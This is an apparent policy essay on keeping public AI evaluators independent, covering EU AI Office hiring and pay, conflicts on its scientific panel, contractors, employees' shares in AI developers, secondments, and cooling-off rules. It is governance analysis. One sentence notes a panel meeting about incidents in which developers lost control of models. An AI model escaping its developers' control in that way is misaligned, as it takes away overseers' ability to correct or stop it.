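The EU Staff Regulations, the employment law for EU officials, forbid an official to take instructions from any government, organisation or person outside her institution. She may not handle a matter if a personal interest, including a family or financial one, could impair her independence. She also may not keep a stake in a company under the Commission's authority if the stake is large enough to compromise her independence. She needs permission for outside work, paid or unpaid.

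Under Article 16, a former official must tell the Commission about any work she intends to take up in the two years after leaving. If the work relates to what she did in her last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission may forbid it or set conditions. If the Commission does not reply within 30 working days, the work counts as approved. Former senior officials are also, in principle, banned for 12 months from lobbying their old colleagues about matters for which the former officials were responsible.

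The EU rule goes further than the main American restrictions because the Commission can stop a former official from taking a job at all. But the rule only requires former officials to ask permission for jobs they take within two years of leaving, and the Commission decides each case itself. Like a British department, it may be reluctant to refuse because refusals could put off recruits.

The Commission used this discretion when a manager who had spent more than 20 years in its competition department joined a multinational company in July 2024 to handle competition and regulatory matters in Brussels. It allowed the move and looked for specific cases in which the manager's earlier work could create a conflict. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, welcomed this approach and found no maladministration.

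Barring former staff from working on their old cases works reasonably well in competition law, where a case concerns a particular merger or cartel. It would be less effective in AI evaluation, because a researcher who knows the AI Office's tests could help a developer prepare every future model without working on an old case. The Commission could forbid her from taking such a job for the full two years after she leaves, but the same tests might still be in use when the ban ends.

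### Recruiting slowly

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Recent advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 with little tax, which would be good pay in academia but is far below what AI companies offer. Dagens PS also blames slow hiring on the EU's rigid pay scales, which leave less room for an allowance like AISI's.

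Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, held the adviser's post by August 2026, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission's list of scientific panel members, last updated in November, also includes him. If he holds both roles, he advises the AI Office from inside while belonging to the panel that is supposed to give it independent advice.

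It is hard to say how many people would be enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Staff numbers affect independence as well as workload. With 36 evaluators across several kinds of risk, only a few people can know any one subject well, and if one of them leaves or is too close to a developer, there may be nobody to check judgments on that subject.

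### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed 60 outside experts to the scientific panel on 1 June 2026. Most work at universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society. They advise on which models are risky enough to need stricter rules and on how to test them. In October they held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

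If a majority of the panel's members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert on their own initiative. The AI Office can use the alert as grounds for an investigation. A request for information from a company needs the support of at least a third of the members, but the AI Office may refuse it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the independence rules for outside experts. During her term, an expert may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. The ban on working for a provider ends with the term. She must also declare other interests, including relevant interests of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declaration. The form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment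 of a scientific panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancies and research funding over the past five years, as well as current investments. The rules require experts to disclose past ties but don't prohibit such ties, so someone who left a developer shortly before applying could still qualify.

The rules are also less clear about an expert's employer. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, deep access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, is on the panel. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo may not count as a contract with Hobbhahn himself, so the main safeguards are his declaration and the panel's secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest. There is no evidence that he has favoured OpenAI, but an evaluator can depend on a developer for access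 even if it takes no money.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) thinks such conflicts are unmanageable. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, and that a provider could challenge a decision in court if the panel did not look impartial. Tech Policy Press's *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* answers that the best experts often have some contact with industry, which need not be a problem if enough panel members have none. The second view is more practical for a panel of 60, where a majority has to approve an alert. It is less convincing for a single task, which the Commission may give to one lead expert and two contributors.

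The panel also depends on the body it advises. The Commission can dismiss members who no longer meet the conditions, and the AI Office helps run the secretariat. Members earn fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an alert they raised on their own initiative would apparently be unpaid. But most have a salary elsewhere, so they can risk their seats on the panel more easily than a contract agent can risk a job.

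### Contractors and their clients

The AI Office also buys help with evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender in six parts, five of them about particular risks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, leads the group that won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years the group will model these risks, propose thresholds, build tests and try to defeat models' safeguards, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

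Unlike the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, these contractors work for the government, so a developer cannot replace one that writes a harsh report. They can still have interests of their own. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, sits on the scientific panel, which advises the office that pays FAR.AI. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), another contractor in the group, SaferAI, helped organise a public letter urging the Commission to use its new powers. SaferAI may be right, but stronger enforcement would probably create more work for evaluators.

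The main complaint about contractors with industry clients was about writing rules, not testing models. In June 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained to the Ombudsman about consultancies that the Commission had hired to help draft the code of practice for general-purpose models (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One consultancy, Wavestone, had agreed to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services and has since set up an evaluation business with Anthropic. The Commission's tender had excluded firms whose conflicting interests might harm their work.

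The Commission denied the groups' related claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others. The groups said the Commission had not responded to them about the consultancies, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The groups' evidence shows a commercial interest, but it does not show that either firm changed the text. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which limited what a consultancy could do alone.

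The Commission had faced this problem before. After it hired the investment firm BlackRock to study banking rules, the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have been more vigilant and that the legal definition of a conflict of interest was too vague for such a case (Agence Europe's *Commission should have been more vigilant in the BlackRock case*). In 2023 the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because of perceived bias, but only after a complaint had led to an inquiry (European Ombudsman, 2023).

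### What permanent status protects

A permanent official can record an unwelcome finding about a company without needing a new contract from her superiors or a new job from the industry. A contract agent, like AISI's fixed-term researchers, has weaker protection against both pressures. Six years is long enough for her old loyalties to fade, if they fade as they did among the SEC's filing reviewers, but she may think most about her next job during her last years in the post.

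Recruiting permanent officials is slow, so the AI Office has turned to contract posts and outside firms for scarce skills that the usual competitions and pay grades cannot supply soon enough. This is a reasonable trade if permanent staff know enough to check the results. Otherwise, the office's permanent officials will have job security but depend on temporary colleagues and contractors for their understanding, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers.

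Permanent status protects an official's job, but it doesn't ensure that the Commission will follow her recommendation. The AI Office is part of the Commission, whose political leaders answer for its decisions, and the Office promotes AI as well as policing it. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in July 2026, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. An evaluator with a job for life can report that an American model breaks the rules, but commissioners who fear a trade dispute may still decide not to fine its developer.

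## Staffing rules for bodies that evaluate AI developers

A public body that tests AI models has to hire its evaluators, pay them, check their financial interests, assign them to companies, decide what they may publish and set terms for when they leave. The older cases suggest a rule for each. But AI evaluators have only a handful of possible employers in industry, which pay far more than any government and partly in shares. Evaluators' knowledge can also go out of date within months.

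### Hiring from a small field

A public evaluator should hire through an open technical test, and a separate body should check how it uses any exceptions to the test. Such tests limit patronage, but there is little evidence that they make officials firmer with companies.

Finding people who can pass the test is the harder problem in AI. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which draws on interviews across government, industry, universities and nonprofits, reports that the vast majority of American AI security specialists work outside the government. Government teams are typically small and overextended, while the leading developers employ hundreds of researchers.

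The number of staff seems to affect what a testing body finds. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US testing centre, then called CAISI, and almost six times its funding, counting part of a loan to the centre as funding. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the US centre found. A lack of talent probably doesn't explain the difference, because the centre's staff include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. But the developers chose what to list, and some of the centre's findings may have stayed inside the government, so the comparison is only suggestive.

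The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from two Republicans and two Democrats, would raise the number of technical experts NIST can hire under a special authority from 15 to 30 and extend that authority to the end of 2035. This would help the American centre grow. But the bill adds no outside check on whom NIST chooses, such as the one the Civil Service Commission provides for AISI.

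### Tours of duty or careers

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, called for specialists to join the American centre for "tours of duty", as FedScoop reported. The alternative is a career service that trains its own evaluators.

The best argument for tours is that knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and had moved on to GPT-6 Astra by September. Someone who left a developer last month knows how it builds and protects its current models, while a long-serving official may know this only from what the company tells her. A specialist may also accept a public salary for a year but not for a whole career.

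The United States already runs a similar scheme, the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which has brought technologists into federal agencies for one-year terms since 2012. Two of the 17 fellows in the 2026 group went to NIST, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*.

The best argument for hiring career staff is that a short tour ends before old loyalties fade. The bias of SEC filing reviewers who came from industry took several years to weaken. A researcher on a one-year tour would also know that her next employer was likely to be one of the companies she was testing. And she would have little protection from politicians. In February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed probationary and short-term staff, including Presidential Innovation Fellows.

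Career staff may also keep up with the field better than supporters of tours of duty expect. The AI Security Institute advertises early access to several developers' models, while company researchers mainly work with their own employer's. A government could hire good engineers and scientists from neighbouring fields and train them on those models. But the training would make them more attractive to developers, so a public body that could not keep its staff would be training people for the industry.

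No study has compared staff on tours with career staff in AI. The evidence on loyalty favours having career staff judge whether a model is safe, but people on tours are probably more useful for designing tests and explaining how developers work. Someone on a tour from OpenAI could help build a test that career staff then run on OpenAI's models. This would be safe only if the career staff understood the test well enough to notice what it left out.

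### What evaluators and developers pay

A public evaluator has to pay enough to attract people who understand the models. Paying more than that does not seem to make them more honest. Studies across countries found no clear link between competitive salaries and less corruption, and some American officials have given up raises to protect a later job in industry.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares yearly base pay for technical specialists, mostly in senior posts. Its company figures come from the websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, so they are less reliable than the public pay scales.

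| Employer | Base pay in US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52,000–109,000 |
| AISI | 126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a nonprofit evaluator | 200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | 241,000–422,000, with some posts above 724,000 |

AISI now advertises salaries of up to £145,000 (about $193,000 at $1.33 to the pound), still below the bottom of the companies' range. The gap is proportionally wider for policy staff, who earn $49,000 to $74,000 at AISI, while the companies pay their policy and legal staff about $199,000 to $290,000. Policy staff help decide what ministers hear about a test, so a public body should consider their salaries as well as its engineers'.

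The table leaves out shares, which can be worth far more than a salary. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that at the end of September, people with options to buy its shares at an earlier, lower price had paper gains of $119 billion. Anthropic then had about 5,300 employees, so an even split would have given each about $22 million. The real distribution is much less even, and former employees hold some of the options.

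Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites an estimate that 96 percent of Anthropic's staff hold more than $1 million in equity. A more cautious estimate, based only on vested equity, which employees keep if they leave, is that about 2,800 current and former employees hold more than $1 million.

No government can match such gains, and new recruits to Anthropic are unlikely to make them either, because their awards start from a much higher share price. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* that scientific institutions should offer collaborative, mission-driven work instead of competing for stars on pay. AISI recruits partly this way, promising researchers early access to models and freedom from product pressure.

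Weber thought that only officials with property of their own could afford to lose their posts. The windfall from Anthropic's listing may therefore help public evaluators, because many technically skilled people no longer need a large salary. Many of them still own shares in the company, though.

### Shares in AI developers

An evaluator should not own shares in any frontier AI developer. The NRC already bans many of its staff from owning shares in nuclear companies, and an auditor can enforce such a rule by checking an evaluator's accounts. No one has studied how owning shares affects AI evaluators, but American customs officers collected far more in fines when their rewards for collecting them changed. This is fairly good evidence that a personal stake influences enforcement.

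People who leave Anthropic may be unable to sell their shares quickly. The terms of its listing generally let current and former employees sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company's 2026 results. Further sale dates extend past its second-quarter 2027 results, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

Suppose a researcher with 100,000 shares leaves Anthropic for AISI and sells as many as she can at those first two opportunities. She would still have 55,000 shares, worth about $4.6 million at the listing price. If a critical report cut the share price by 5 percent, she would lose about $228,000, more than a year's pay at AISI's top rate.

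She should take no part in testing Anthropic's models until she has sold all her shares in the company. Until then, she should also not test its rivals' models, because a harsh finding about OpenAI could raise the value of her Anthropic shares. That rules out most of AISI's important work, although she could still train colleagues or build general testing software.

Anthropic requires most employees to use trading plans for later share sales. These plans set the number of shares, price and date in advance, and many employees must wait 60 days before their first sale, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. A public body could ask recruits to make similar plans. This would stop an evaluator from timing a sale around a test result. She would still gain if the price rose before the sale date, so she would also need to recuse herself from tests of the company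 whose shares she holds.

Requiring recruits to sell their shares immediately could be very expensive for them. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic let selected shareholders, including former employees, sell at $25.91 a share. Someone who sold 100,000 shares then to join a public evaluator would have received $2.6 million for shares that were worth $8.3 million in November. A public body that wants such people may have to let them sell gradually and give them other work in the meantime, which could take years if the company has not listed.

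Unvested shares and options create a different problem. About $46 billion of the $119 billion in option gains had not yet vested. Employees normally lose unvested awards when they leave, which gives them a strong reason not to join a public body. A developer could offer to let the awards continue vesting while a researcher works for the government. The government should refuse, because the developer would in effect be paying part of her salary.

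### Staff on someone else's payroll

Secondees and fellows may still depend on an outside employer even if they own no shares in a developer. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, American agencies can borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits, which usually keep paying them.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such post in the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser, had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university monthly.

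CSET received $97 million, almost all its funding, from the foundation Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on the export of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new administration to keep such limits.

Buchanan said that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that President Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid his White House salary. His link to Anthropic was through a research centre, a foundation and an investor, and the company's letter came years after he joined the government. The documents show that people with similar views had connections to the same donor, but not that the donor influenced policy.

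In other cases, outsiders have paid for an official's work. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) cites a Politico report that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid a member of the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. The office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

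The Horizon Institute, a nonprofit, has placed 15 fellows in congressional offices and others in the White House and the Defense and Commerce Departments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Many later get full-time government jobs. Such fellows bring skills that an office may be unable to afford. Even if donors only support people who already agree with them, they can still increase the number of officials who share their views.

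The Senate bill would require more disclosure about "temporary fellows", which it defines as fellows, contractors, consultants and others who work for an agency without being federal employees. Before a fellow starts AI work under the bill, the fellow and the agency head would have to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions. Each year the agency's inspector general would report how many fellows the agency used, what they did, who paid them and whether the agency had followed the rule.

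The audit would reveal a payment like the one from Schmidt Futures only if the auditor looked beyond the organisation that issued it. In a case like Buchanan's, the audit would list Georgetown as the payer but need not mention Open Philanthropy or its donor's shares. It could also be hard to decide whether evaluating a model is an inherently governmental function. A fellow might write the whole assessment and an official merely sign it, much as patent supervisors approve examiners' decisions as a formality.

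A public evaluator should pay its own staff wherever it can. When it borrows someone from another organization, it should publish the names of that organization's largest donors and any stakes those donors hold in AI developers. It should not let that person evaluate a company in which one of those donors has a stake.

Giving shares to charity only partly solves the problem. In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally, but the charity still has more to spend when Anthropic does well. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, the news site that compared AISI with the American centre. Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares, in some cases three to one, so Anthropic shares may soon provide even more of the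 money for AI research and policy.

### Postings inside a company

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. California's governor has also asked a group of experts whether the state should require developers to host evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

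An evaluator should not work inside a company that used to employ her, and she should rotate to a new assignment after a fixed time. The evidence for time limits is modest, because the best experiment changed officials every round, far more often than any regulator could. But rotation should lose less useful knowledge in AI than in nuclear power, because much of what an evaluator learned about a developer two years ago concerns models the developer has already replaced.

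The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If each hosts four evaluators for at most three years, the public body has 20 posts to fill and must replace about 20 ÷ 3, or seven, evaluators a year. The reserve it needs is

people in reserve = replacements per year × years of training

The body needs seven people in reserve at any time if training takes a year, or three or four if it takes six months. But some evaluators will leave early. If a fifth of them resign each year, the average posting lasts about 2.2 years instead of three, and the body must fill about nine posts a year. With a year's training, it would need about 29 people to keep 20 posts filled.

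AISI could fill these 29 posts from its more than 100 technical staff. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, so it would have only seven left for everything else. Even with the 30 experts in the Senate bill, the American centre would have only one to spare. People on one-year tours could not fill many of these posts if training took up most of their time in government.

Evaluators who finish a posting could form much of the reserve. One who had spent three years at Google could check colleagues' reports at headquarters for a year and then take a posting at OpenAI. The body would then need about six new recruits a year instead of nine, allowing for resignations among all 29 people. Some of what the evaluator knew about Google's secrets would also go out of date during the year at headquarters, before she started evaluating a rival.

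### Publishing findings

A public evaluator should publish its findings by a fixed deadline and name the people who led the test. Public results seem to have helped strict SEC lawyers build a reputation, which suggests that publication may encourage evaluators to be tough. The order that stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments may have removed that incentive.

Publishing findings also lets outsiders see how officials used them. Before the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, the American centre seems to have tested one of them. But Transformer reports that the centre's work had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The officials may have had good reasons that the test did not cover. Without a published finding, Congress and the public cannot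 tell whether the test supported the restriction.

Timing publication is harder with AI. Some details have to stay secret while attackers could use them, but a report that appears a year late may describe a model that few people still use. The testing body could publish a short summary when a company releases a model, and the details once the company has fixed any weaknesses found or after a set number of months. A law or public rule should set that limit, because a minister who can extend it case by case can delay an embarrassing report until people have lost interest.

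### Leaving for a developer

An evaluator who starts talking to a developer about a job should tell her managers and stop testing that developer's models. This rule is harder to apply when there are only five developers, because someone talking to two of them would have to give up about two fifths of her work and might be tempted to keep the talks secret. Random checks of her earlier tests would then be a useful second protection.

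A ban on later employment is also more severe in AI than in American banking, where a senior examiner can immediately join a rival of the bank she examined. If an AI evaluator had to avoid every developer, much of her profession would be closed to her. At the companies' European pay rates, a technical specialist who waited a year unpaid would lose at least $241,000 in salary, and her skills would become dated. Few people would take a public job on those terms, so the public body would have to pay its former evaluators during the wait.

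Suppose 20 of 100 technical staff leave AISI each year and it pays each of them £145,000 for a 12-month cooling-off period:

20 × £145,000 = £2.9 million

That is about 4 percent of AISI's £66 million budget. The estimate is high in one respect, because it uses AISI's top salary of £145,000. At an average of £105,000, the cost would be £2.1 million. Pension contributions, if AISI continued them, would add up to about £22,000 a person.

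AISI could afford this, but £2.9 million could instead pay 20 more evaluators at the same salary to repeat their colleagues' tests. In the model economists fitted to American pay records, catching lenient officials more often reduced leniency far more than lengthening the cooling-off period. Extra evaluators would also find honest mistakes, which a cooling-off period cannot do.

A narrower rule would leave money for both. AISI could require a paid waiting period only for people who had worked on unreleased models or secret tests and were leaving for a developer or a firm that developers pay. If the rule covered 8 of the 20 leavers and the wait lasted six months, it would cost £580,000 at the top salary, less than 1 percent of the budget. Six months may be long enough if AISI replaces its secret tests in that time.

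A former evaluator's contacts are likely to stay useful for longer. American companies that hired former officials gained contracts as a result for about two years after the officials left government. AISI could therefore ban former evaluators from lobbying their old colleagues for two years. It would not have to pay them during the ban, because they could work for a developer.
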